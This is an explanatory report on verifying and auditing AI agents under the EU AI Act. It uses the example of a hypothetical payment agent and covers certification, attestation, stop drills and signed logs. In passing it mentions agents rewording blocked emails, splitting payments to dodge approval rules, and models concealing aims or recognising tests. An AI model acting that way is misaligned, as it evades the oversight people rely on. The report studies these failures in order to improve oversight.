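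The legal effect is different, however, because the provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current agent protocols can establish that someone authorised an agent, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. For a high-risk system, the declaration at least partly establishes who is responsible, because it commits one identified company.

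Finally, the provider attaches the CE marking, the sign on products that meet EU rules, and registers the system in an EU database. For most high-risk systems, the entry is public and machine-readable, and it includes the declaration and the instructions for use. A supplier could look up a high-risk agent there, much as Capucci hopes people will look up manifests. But the supplier couldn't use the database to identify Marlow's finance manager, because the provider writes the entry and private deployers don't have to register.

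After the sale, the provider must monitor how the agent performs, report serious incidents, and correct, disable or recall the agent if it no longer complies. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

### Application dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. It did so because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were behind schedule.

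According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 47, on the declaration of conformity, is in Section 5, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it has nothing to apply to, because the postponed sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that a declaration would confirm.

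Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider sells the first copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early, although few AI agents are likely to keep the same design for long.

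The late documents are the harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that those methods meet the requirements.

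Nannini and colleagues described the state of the drafts in April 2026. The standard on quality management had completed its public consultation in January. The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, the one that could settle what a log must contain and how a stop button should work, was still a confidential working draft. To save time, CEN and CENELEC planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful consultation vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Even if they succeed, the Commission must cite the standards before anyone gains the presumption.

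Until then, providers have general duties and little official help in applying them to agents. In early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, had published no guidance on agents, and the Act's official help desk described its thinking on them as preliminary. The delay weakens the argument for regulation, since "appropriate" logging is not much more precise than "basic" logging until somebody defines it. But the EU has given specific bodies the job of defining "appropriate", while nobody has a duty to define "basic".

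### Self-assessment with penalties

The provider of the credit-scoring agent judges its own product, as Marlow does in its manifest. Such self-assessment is common in AI rules. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, the kind of model on which most agents run, and only six were in binding law. Ninety of the 136 involved self-assessment and thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice.

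These figures show that a government can regulate AI without arranging for anyone independent to check the systems. They count provisions rather than assessments, so they do not show how often companies assess themselves in practice, and they cover guidance, strategies and draft laws as well as laws in force. Most of the provisions on testing name a type of test without stating what counts as a pass. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear only four times, three of them in a framework for government agencies in New South Wales and one in Indian guidelines.

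A binding law adds obligations around the provider's self-assessment. A provider that sells a high-risk system in the EU cannot opt out, and it has to address stopping and logging even if the answers are embarrassing. It must keep the technical documentation and the declaration for ten years, whereas Marlow can change its manifest at any time. The minimum retention period for logs is much shorter. If the tiler discovers a problem eight months after a payment, the documentation will still describe how logging worked, but the record of that payment may be gone unless another law required Marlow to keep it.

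Inspection matters more than any of these, because it lets someone compare the document with the system. National market surveillance authorities will carry out most inspections. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, and the European Union has set out the Office's powers over these agents in detail. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give them access to the AI system and explain it. They could ask the provider to start a test payment run and press the stop button. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, so a supplier doesn't need a contract with Marlow to raise the matter.

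Regulators can also fine providers for false answers. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €20 million for misleading an authority. Small and mid-sized companies face the lower figure, so Marlow, with a turnover of €4 million, would risk at most €40,000.

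Under the Act, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" for information from the AI Office, but any answer it gives must be correct, and a misleading one can lead to a fine. Manifests could work the same way, with companies free to publish nothing but liable for misleading statements in what they publish. The Act's fine doesn't cover manifests published on a website, because it applies to answers given to authorities and notified bodies. Consumer law may apply to manifests instead.

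These powers are untested because the high-risk rules have never applied. There is no evidence yet on how often authorities will inspect agents or whether the prospect of a fine makes providers assess themselves more honestly.

### A trial of self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested self-assessment on a system that recognises emotions from faces, originally built for an interactive film whose story changes with the viewer's expression. They used an assessment catalogue that works like a long questionnaire with six parts, published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Since the original software was no longer maintained, they rebuilt it and assessed the copy for reliability and fairness.

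The existing documentation gave accuracy figures, and the rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions correctly about 54% of the time. Testing showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, which was not apparent from the accuracy figures. Guessing among four options would give 25%. They then built a larger model, added training images and labelled the images by gender, race and age to compare groups. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum for the assessment, and confidence rose to 79%. The two accuracy figures come from different collections of images, so some of the gain may reflect the data rather than the model.

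The trial is good evidence that honest self-assessment can improve a product, particularly when it includes tests as well as paperwork. It also shows how much discretion the assessor has. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only about 46%, but the system still passed on fairness. Autischer and colleagues explained that they could not find more training data and that older people were not the film's main audience. They accepted that other uses would require a fix. This is a reasonable judgement about an art installation, and they reported it openly, but a company selling a product could use the same reasoning to excuse a more serious failing.

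Passing the assessment did not amount to legal conformity. No harmonised standards were available to give a presumption of compliance, and the Fraunhofer catalogue, which predates the final Act, is not one. Autischer and colleagues also had no quality management system or plan for monitoring the product after sale, and had not carried out the formal procedure that ends in an EU declaration. They left out four of the catalogue's six parts, including the one on autonomy and control, the part most relevant to who can stop an agent. Even a complete self-assessment would have been the wrong procedure, because emotion recognition is a biometric use, and Article 43 requires a notified body to assess such uses for as long as no harmonised standards or official substitutes exist.

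Companies could easily make a similar mistake in a manifest, for example by citing a genuine certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate concerns how the company manages AI and does not show that a particular agent meets the Act.

### How well the Act fits agents

Critics argue that the Act suits products that stay the same after sale, whereas agents often change. An agent can store memories, adjust to feedback and gain access to new tools, and the company that hosts its model can update the model. Nannini and colleagues call the result behavioural drift. Suppose the credit-scoring agent remembers which customers paid late and gradually begins to refuse anyone from those customers' neighbourhoods. Nobody has edited the software, but the agent no longer behaves as it did when the provider assessed it.

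The legal question is whether this drift counts as a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. If it does, the agent needs a new assessment, and the old declaration no longer describes it accurately. A provider that cannot trace the drift cannot tell whether a new assessment is needed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

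That conclusion can be read as a defence of the Act. If a company cannot tell how its agent's behaviour has changed, it probably should not use the agent to decide who gets credit. The Act also allows for agents that change within limits. A provider can describe planned changes in the first assessment, and the log must help people identify possible substantial modifications. In practice, the provider might fix the model version, restrict what the agent can remember and repeat a set of test cases every week. These measures could make some agents less capable or more expensive, but that is a consequence of using them for high-risk decisions and does not prove that the law is unworkable.

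Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) don't capture how agents fail. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. It performed some tasks competently and failed unpredictably at others, and people could easily talk it into bad decisions. A test of single answers could miss these failures. Human oversight could miss them too, because companies buy agents so that nobody has to watch every step, and a stop button is of little use to someone who isn't watching. The Act does require oversight to match a system's autonomy, so an agent that acts alone for hours should need stronger controls than one that waits for approval, but the standards have yet to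 settle details such as how much stronger.

Another difficulty is that several companies share responsibility for one agent. Marlow knows how it uses the agent, the provider knows how the software works, and the model's developer knows how the model was trained and when it will change. The Act already required the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus partly addresses the difficulty by making breaches of that duty punishable by fines. But the rule exempts most free and open-source components and doesn't cover agents outside the high-risk class.

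Enforcement may also be too slow. If a national authority suspects a problem with an agent that the AI Office supervises, it must send a reasoned request, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. An agent could make thousands of payments in that time. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments will pay for the technical expertise that supervision requires. The Omnibus provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, but subject to the normal budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any particular sum.

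Nannini and colleagues accept several of these difficulties but don't think the Act needs a separate category for agents. They regard its neutral definition of an AI system as a deliberate choice that keeps the law applicable as designs change. They think a provider should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because those facts determine which laws apply. That inventory would also make a better manifest than Marlow's, which omits both the connection to the bank and the company that hosts the model.

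## The case for independent verification

A company that publishes a manifest judges for itself whether its claims are true, and so do most providers that complete a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Advocates of independent verification see this as a weakness of both manifests and conformity assessments. They argue that a declaration deserves trust only when someone other than its author can check it, whether a law requires the check or a customer asks for it.

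*The Agent Compliance Disclosure (ACD) Protocol for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes an agent that asks a bank for access and states that it follows strict rules. A language model can produce that statement whether or not anything enforces the rules, so the bank cannot distinguish a controlled agent from one whose owner told it to claim controls. Sato's draft therefore requires the software that enforces the rules, rather than the model, to produce and sign the disclosure.

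### Tying a manifest to one version

The easiest check is whether the manifest describes the software Marlow has. The manifest names version 1.0.0, but the provider could ship different software under the same number. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, would reveal this because changing a single character of the file produces a different code. The provider could calculate a hash of the agent's program, instructions and settings, put it in the manifest and sign the result. An inspector could then recalculate the hash from Marlow's copy and compare the two.

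In Sato's proposal, the disclosure identifies an agent's rules by a hash of the policy file in force. A payment company can therefore confirm before the first transaction that the rules include, for example, screening against sanctions lists. Sato states that this does not establish whether the agent is trustworthy or the rules are adequate, which the payment company has to judge. Like AAIF, the proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, and it expires on 30 December 2026 unless Sato renews it.

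A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. Marlow could keep the approved version and run a different one. The hash also can't cover parts of the agent that Marlow doesn't have, such as the hosted language model.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can show which software a machine has loaded. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor calculates its hash and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider can check the signature against the chip maker's public records and compare the hash with the one in the manifest. If both checks pass, the company is running the same version it showed its auditors, at least on that machine.

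*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they are in use. It rates enclave attestation "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration work. In May 2026, Google rented out enclaves for general computing and Nvidia's AI chips supported them, but none of the four large model services Ansari examined offered customers an attestation of the model that answered their requests.

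Ansari estimates that two other, more ambitious techniques are five to ten years away. The first, a zero-knowledge proof, would show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model, but generating one for a large model costs far more than any business would pay. The second, a certificate for each answer, would tie the answer to the input, the model and the enclave. Researchers have designed such certificates, but no vendor in the review offers them.

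The provider could probably run the agent's own program in an enclave now, but the attestation wouldn't cover the hosted model. Attestation also can't confirm that the finance manager is at work, and it identifies software without assessing its quality. The chip's signature would be valid even if Marlow's stop button worked only between runs.

### Conformance test suites

Someone has to run the software to find out whether the stop button works. A conformance suite is a set of automatic tests that run the software and compare the results with a written specification. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* describes the suite for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which sits between an agent and its tools and allows or blocks each action. The suite has nine test files, one per specification, and three levels: Baseline, Standard and Advanced.

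Even the Baseline tests cover controls that Marlow needs. The toolkit must intercept every tool call before it takes effect, and the same request under the same policy must always get the same decision. One possible decision is to "step up" a request, which can send it to a person for approval. Marlow's 5,000-euro rule could work this way. If the policy check crashes, the toolkit must block the action, so a fault during the night would delay payments rather than let them all through. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so editing an entry later breaks the chain of hashes.

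Tests like these find gaps in written specifications. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft on checking agents' records, reports a trial of two independently written programs meant to reach the same results. They agreed on only a minority of the shared test cases, partly because both relied on an unwritten assumption.

The weakness of Microsoft's scheme is that the company making the claim runs the tests. It then links to the results, or shows them to the project's maintainers in confidence, and asks for a place on the public list. This is still first-party assessment, but it is much better than a bare manifest because others with the software can rerun the tests. There is some reason to rerun them, since Microsoft lists its own .NET version at the Standard level, which covers six specifications, but names tests for only two, although the entry may be incomplete.

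Advanced claims need stronger evidence, including measurements from secure hardware and a sample of the log. Microsoft says this level is necessary when a regulator or counterparty cannot trust the operator, as in the tiler's case. None of the four outside implementations that Microsoft names has reached that level.

A pass is also weak evidence that Marlow has set the toolkit up correctly. If somebody types 50,000 instead of 5,000 into the payment policy, the toolkit will enforce the wrong limit consistently and still pass every test.

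### Certification by an outside body

In certification, an outsider examines the agent and the company behind it. The most prominent scheme for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits for the scheme, an auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. Schellman, another auditor, lists tests for unauthorised tool calls, which for Marlow's agent would include payments it had no permission to make. The scheme also requires named owners for oversight and plans for AI failures. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that companies must keep logs to help investigate incidents, "where permitted". These firms sell audits or advice, so their descriptions are partly advertising, but the scheme covers people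 and procedures that a test suite can't check.

AIUC-1 gained support quickly in 2026. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, announced that certified companies could display the AIUC-1 mark on its public registry. In October the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in launching an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The case closest to Marlow's came in November, when the finance software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). BlackLine is in the position of Marlow's provider, and a tiler who knows nothing about software could look for the mark.

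However, the certificate has a limited scope, and the vendor chooses which agent to submit. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. AIUC accredits the auditors, whereas outside accreditation bodies supervise certifiers for many older standards.

Above all, a certificate for the provider's product would not show how Marlow uses it. AIUC accepts this in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. AIUC recommends that for higher-risk uses, financial institutions document a conclusion about each deployment and update it over time. It says the reviewers should be functionally independent, and the institution should bring in outside reviewers if it lacks the skills, the independence or access to the evidence. By that standard, somebody would have to test the agent at Marlow.

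### Testing the invoice agent

The stopping claim is the easiest to test. A tester, perhaps from Marlow's bank, loads a batch of a hundred one-cent payments to an account the tester controls. Partway through the run, the tester asks Marlow to halt the agent. The tester records how long it takes somebody to press the button, how long the agent then keeps sending instructions, and how many payments leave in the meantime. If the agent stops within two seconds of the button being pressed, but it takes twenty minutes to find the finance manager, Marlow needs a deputy rather than better software. If all hundred payments go out even though someone pressed the button during the run, the manifest's "mid-execution" entry is false. The tester should also check that Marlow's accounts match the bank's records, and repeat the drill when the manager is on holiday.

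The tester checks the log by planting two invoices. One comes from an invented supplier who is not on the approved list, and the agent should refuse to pay it. The other is for 6,000 euros from an approved supplier who knows about the test, and the agent should wait for approval before paying. The tester records when each invoice arrived and what it contained, then asks Marlow for the log and looks for both. A missing entry proves that logging has a gap. If both entries are there, logging worked that day, but the provider could switch it off next month, so the tester should repeat the test without warning.

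The promise not to keep personal data is much harder to check than a halt, which people can watch. The tester could put an invented name and address on an invoice and search Marlow's systems for them a month later. Finding a copy would prove that the promise was broken, but finding none would show only that there was no copy in the places searched. To prove that nobody kept one, the tester would have to search everywhere it could be, including backups, error reports, the agent's memory and the systems of the company that hosts the model.

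If the log contains every invoice the agent read, as an investigator would want, it stores names and bank details, and Marlow can't truthfully answer "false" in the data field. Marlow could instead make a narrower promise that a tester could check in an afternoon, such as deleting invoices from two named databases after thirty days.

### How much access evaluators get

Evaluators of AI models also face claims that they cannot check from outside. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates how much access to an AI system is assumed by the evidence for each of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. The lowest level of access is asking a model questions, the next is reading its documentation, and higher levels involve examining its internal workings. The paper compares these estimates with the access that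 outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, routinely get under voluntary agreements, which is mostly the lowest level.

They rated an instrument green if evaluators can routinely check its claims, amber if evaluators could partly check them with better access under controlled conditions, and red if checking them would require access that independent evaluators don't currently have. Their full table has sixteen amber ratings, three red and none that is fully green. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no rating. The red ratings are for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53 on the most advanced models, and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. AI Verify was rated highest because its criteria are mostly things that tests can measure, such as robustness to specified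 inputs.

A law can be binding and still require claims that outsiders cannot verify. But Seth and Sankarapu's ratings are rough. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts and used secondary sources for the rest. The colours also depend on more than evaluators' access. SB 53 and South Korea's AI law both rely on tests and documents, yet SB 53 is red and the Korean law amber, apparently because SB 53 involves more ambitious claims about catastrophic risk. The comparison is best read as an informed judgement that evaluators have too little access, not as a measurement of the shortfall.

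Seth and Sankarapu's account of which claims tests can settle is more useful for manifests. Behavioural tests can show that a system has some ability or that its errors stay within a limit, but not that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals its aim during the test gives the same answers as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu also cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use, so an invoice planted as a test should look as ordinary as possible.

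Tests can settle Marlow's claims about stopping and logging, but not its promise never to pay an unlisted supplier, because a hundred correct refusals do not prove that it will always refuse. Marlow would do better to have its bank reject payments to any account that is not on the list, and then let a tester attempt such a payment.

### Verification under self-regulation

In Ansari's assessment, an industry could not organise all these checks itself. Ansari rates how useful each of the twenty mechanisms would be under national regulation, an international agreement, industry self-regulation, and rules that cloud platforms impose on their customers. Three of the eighty combinations are rated as blocked, all under self-regulation: enclave attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and certificates for each answer. These mechanisms need a trusted outsider to give the cryptographic evidence meaning,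 and pure self-regulation has none because the companies that follow the rules are also the only ones that set them. Ansari rates enclave attestation as a central tool under an international agreement, where several countries could share a verification body.

Marlow's agent shows why independent verification matters. A chip can sign the hash of the running program, but somebody has to establish that this hash belongs to a program with a working stop button. If only the provider vouches for that, the tiler still has to trust the provider.

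The finding is partly true by definition, because Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certification body. AIUC-1 is voluntary but uses outside auditors, so it falls outside that definition. Ansari also accepts that accredited laboratories or auditors set up by an industry could change the ratings. The analysis is therefore a good argument for an independent verifier, but it leaves open whether a government has to create one. The ratings are also one person's judgements. A second rater checked a sample of Ansari's scores for technical readiness but none of the scores for the four arrangements.

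### Attesting the action instead of the agent

Another approach is to focus less on describing the agent and more on checking each important action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) compares this to how society governs doctors. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence, a verified patient record and a check for dangerous interactions, and a different source confirms each one, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts. In the proposed system, an agent may plan freely but cannot carry out certain actions until independent sources have confirmed the conditions for them.

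Salfeld-Nebgen's worked examples are prescribing drugs and releasing software. For a release, three services must confirm that the software passed its tests, that at least two reviewers approved it and that a scan found no serious security flaws. Applied to a payment of 6,000 euros to the tiler, the procedure would be:

1. The agent declares the payment to a gatekeeper program, which returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
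2. The agent collects signed statements. The purchasing system confirms the order, the supplier register confirms that Marlow has approved the tiler, the bank confirms who owns the account, and the finance manager approves the amount.
3. The gatekeeper checks every signature. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse last month's approval.
4. The gatekeeper applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts and refuses the payment if anything is missing. Only the gatekeeper has the password for the bank account.
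5. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals tampering, so that others can check the decision again later.

Unlike a manifest, this evidence is about one payment on one day, so it remains useful even if the provider has updated the agent since anyone last tested it. The agent also can't forge the sources' statements, because it doesn't have their signing keys.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges three limits of verification. The sources can be wrong, so an intruder who adds a fake supplier to the register will get a genuine confirmation. Facts can change between the check and the payment, although short expiry times reduce this risk. An agent can also pursue a bad aim through steps that are each allowed. For example, it could avoid the approval rule by splitting 6,000 euros into two payments of 3,000, unless the policy adds them together.

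Independent evidence is also harder to get at a small company. Marlow runs the purchasing system and the supplier register and employs the finance manager, so in the tiler's case only the bank's statement comes from an outsider. The method also does little to check the promise about data, because the agent could copy an invoice without asking the gatekeeper for anything. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype, but the case for it rests on examples and the record of human institutions rather than on trials with agents in use.

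### Cost, trade secrets and changes after testing

Whether small companies can afford outside checks, the usual objection to them, depends on the check. Comparing hashes costs almost nothing, and a stop drill might take two people an afternoon. But CompliancePoint estimates that certification takes five to ten weeks for organisations that already have AI governance in place, which Marlow almost certainly doesn't. It would make more sense for the provider to get the certificate and for Marlow to run the drill. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise thinks that collecting several signed statements is worth the delay for high-stakes actions but may not be for routine ones. Marlow could reserve the full procedure for large payments and new suppliers.

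Providers also worry that auditors will see their trade secrets. This is a weak reason to refuse tests of the claims in Marlow's manifest, since the tester in a stop drill needs a clock and a bank statement but no source code. The objection is stronger when evaluators want to look inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which the evaluator works inside an enclave and the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay sealed. The evaluator would repeat the developer's experiments on the model's internal activity, such as training a simple program to predict from it whether the model is about to refuse a dangerous request.

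The two sides would agree on the computing budget in advance, perhaps one day on a single high-end chip. This would keep the cost down and prevent the evaluator from searching the model for anything it can find. The evaluator would publish the result even if the experiments failed. Seth and Sankarapu think some of this is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (weights), but not yet for those above 405 billion. A developer of the largest models could therefore still argue that no secure method exists.

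The most serious objection to independent verification is that an agent can change after testing. A certificate describes an agent as it was during the audit, and a hash reveals later changes to the program but not to the hosted model. Wasi and colleagues point out that even an unchanged model may behave differently in situations that certification did not cover. Sensiba reports that AIUC updates its standard every quarter, which keeps the requirements current but does not by itself mean that any particular agent is retested. Microsoft's rules let a company keep an old claim after a new version of the specifications appears, so a buyer has to check which version the claim was for.

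Mih argues that when a claim combines records from several parties, people should recheck conformance whenever one of the parts changes, rather than rely on a one-time certificate. Automated tests make this practical for software. The provider could rerun its test suite after every update, and the manifest could expire if no new result arrived. Marlow could require the model's host to give notice of changes, and could repeat the stop drill every few months and whenever a new finance manager starts.

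## What a manifest can prove after an incident

Stop drills and certificates help people predict how an agent will behave, but after an incident people need to know what the agent did and whether anybody broke a promise or a rule. Supporters expect the manifest to help because Marlow's claims are already on record. Sceptics answer that those claims don't show what the agent did. How much a manifest proves depends largely on what other evidence survives.

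In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, which means producing and keeping enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to make those judgments.

### Five conditions for a verdict

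In this framework an auditor's verdict has five parts, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each part needs its own evidence:

- The action (s) is the payment, email or database query in question. The log must contain it in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it. If the log notes that the agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer, the auditor knows only that something happened.
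- The context (c) includes retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose a policy check blocks an email and the agent sends a reworded version. A log with only the second email would make this look like a routine message.
- The policy judgement (ν) is "comply" or "violate", measured against a stated rule.
- The responsible party (r) is often a chain, from the user through the agent and its tools to an outside service. Many logs show only the last link.
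- The integrity guarantee (σ) protects the record against later changes. Without it, an auditor cannot rely on the evidence for the other four.

The policy judgement can also fail because the log lacks a necessary field. Nian and colleagues prove that if a field needed to decide whether an agent followed a rule is missing from every relevant entry, compliance cannot be decided from that log, however many events it contains. For example, Marlow's rule is that payments above 5,000 euros need approval. If the log has no field for approvals, even ten million entries will not show whether anyone approved a payment of 6,000 euros.

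The proof is simple, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, but it matters in practice because whoever designs the log decides, perhaps years before an incident, which promises anyone will be able to check. A deployer should therefore ask which log field would show a breach of each promise in its manifest.

The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge which details could do so. An organisation must also set its own thresholds for how complete a log has to be, and Nian and colleagues offer no tested values.

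### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection from 0 to 3. The right-hand column below applies each level to an attempt to change a payment entry unnoticed.

| Level | Protection | What the person would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Permission to edit the database |
| 1 | Append-only storage, which prevents deletion and reordering | A way around the storage system's restrictions |
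| 2 | A chain of hashes, in which each entry depends on the one before | Control of the whole log, to recalculate every later hash |
| 3 | Digital signatures on entries or batches | The signing key as well |

At level 3, an outsider can check the log without trusting the system that produced it. But the level doesn't specify who holds the signing key. If Marlow holds it, Marlow can rewrite the log, recalculate the hashes and sign everything again. According to IETF's *EP Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft, a log that the operator controls is not by itself "portable evidence against a dishonest or unavailable operator". The draft accepts ordinary logging where everyone involved trusts one organisation and nobody needs to show the evidence elsewhere. That exception doesn't cover the tiler, who is in a dispute with Marlow.

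A simple remedy is to send the latest hash to an outsider every day. Marlow could still rewrite last month's entries, but the new chain would not match the hash the outsider received. Sending the hash does not help if the agent recorded a false entry or never recorded the event.

### Evidence from a scan, a firewall and missing logs

To test whether today's agents meet these conditions, Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with a program that checks code for security flaws without running it. The program reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The argument is that a system with unchecked inputs or unauthenticated agents is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

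That is plausible, but the scan counted security flaws, not missing log fields. A project could have many flaws and a good log, or the reverse. Several of the six are also research projects that were not built to make payments, such as Generative Agents, which simulates characters in a small town. The figure supports a general worry about agent software but is weak evidence about the log of a commercial payment product.

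The evidence that good logs add little delay is stronger. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so no one at Marlow would notice. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%).

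The timing result rules out slowdown as a reason not to protect an agent's records, but it does not cover the resources needed to store the records, manage the keys or choose the right fields. Aegis records the immediate executor of an action better than the chain of delegation behind it, so responsibility remains the weakest of the five parts.

In the remaining experiments, which concern missing logs, Nian and colleagues hid a statistical pattern in the words each agent produced, so that an auditor with the right key could later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, that fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. An investigator could use a result like the one from the harsher test as a lead,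 but not as grounds for blaming anyone.

The method might help Marlow identify which of several agents drafted an email, if somebody had installed it beforehand. It could not show whether the email broke a rule, and it would not work on a bank transfer, which contains hardly any text.

Members of the same group built the tools that produced all three sets of results, as they acknowledge. They have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish.

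### One forged invoice

On Tuesday 6 October 2026, a fraudster emails Marlow two invoices in the tiler's name. Each is for 4,800 euros and gives the fraudster's bank account. The agent pays the first at 09:14. A minute later it emails a confirmation to the fraudster and attaches one of the tiler's genuine old invoices, which shows the tiler's home address and bank details. The finance manager notices the payment and presses the stop button at 09:20, but the second payment leaves at 09:22. Marlow's accounts now show the tiler's real bill as paid, and the tiler complains.

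Suppose the only evidence is the manifest and Marlow's bank statement. The manifest contains the promises and names Marlow as the agent's owner. If somebody kept a dated copy, it can also provide a date. The bank statement shows two payments of 4,800 euros, so the agent kept to the 5,000-euro rule, unless that rule counts related payments together. Neither document shows when anyone pressed the stop button, and the tiler may never learn about the email.

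The provider may also keep an ordinary log, with a time and a short description for each event, in a database that its staff can edit. From this log, the tiler can see that the agent sent an email and that the second payment followed the stop request. But the log doesn't identify the attachment. If the provider maintains that the stop request arrived at 09:23, after the second payment, the log would settle very little, whichever time it shows, because staff could have edited the entry. Records from the bank and the email server can confirm the times of the payments and the email, but not when somebody pressed a button inside Marlow.

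A signed log with the right fields would resolve most of this. In this example, the log records each action in full, the provider holds the signing key, and a timestamping company receives the latest hash every ten minutes. The log shows that the agent checked the tiler's name against the approved list but never compared the account number. It shows the stop request at 09:20:10 and the agent's second payment instruction at 09:22:03, almost two minutes later. It also identifies the attachment and the address that received it.

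| Part of the verdict | Manifest and bank statement | With an ordinary log | With a signed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Two payments | Two payments and an email | Two payments, and an email with a known attachment |
| Context | None | A stop request at a disputed time | A stop request 113 seconds before the second instruction |
| Rule on payments above 5,000 euros | Complied | Complied | Complied |
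| Rule on unlisted suppliers | Undecidable | Undecidable | Depends on the meaning of "supplier" |
| Promise of a halt during a run | Undecidable | Probably broken | Broken on that day |
| Responsible party | Marlow, as owner | Marlow and its agent | Marlow, its agent and the manager who acted, with the provider's share unclear |
| Integrity | The bank's records only | Level 0 | Level 3, with hashes held outside |

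Even the signed log can't show whether the agent broke the rule on unlisted suppliers, because Marlow worded the rule loosely. The agent complied if "supplier" means the name on the invoice, since the tiler is on the list, but it broke the rule twice if "supplier" means whoever receives the money. Marlow could have avoided this ambiguity by promising to pay only account numbers on the approved list.

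The provider's share of the blame also remains unclear. The log shows that the agent skipped the account check, but not whether the provider left the check out of the product or Marlow turned it off. An investigator would need the history of the agent's settings, and probably the contract, to tell which. The manifest doesn't help because it has no field for the provider.

Without the manifest, the signed log would show the same conduct but no broken promise. This matters most for the stop button, because a general duty of care might not require a halt in the middle of a run, but Marlow told everyone that it had a stop button.

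### Interruption, logging and data handling

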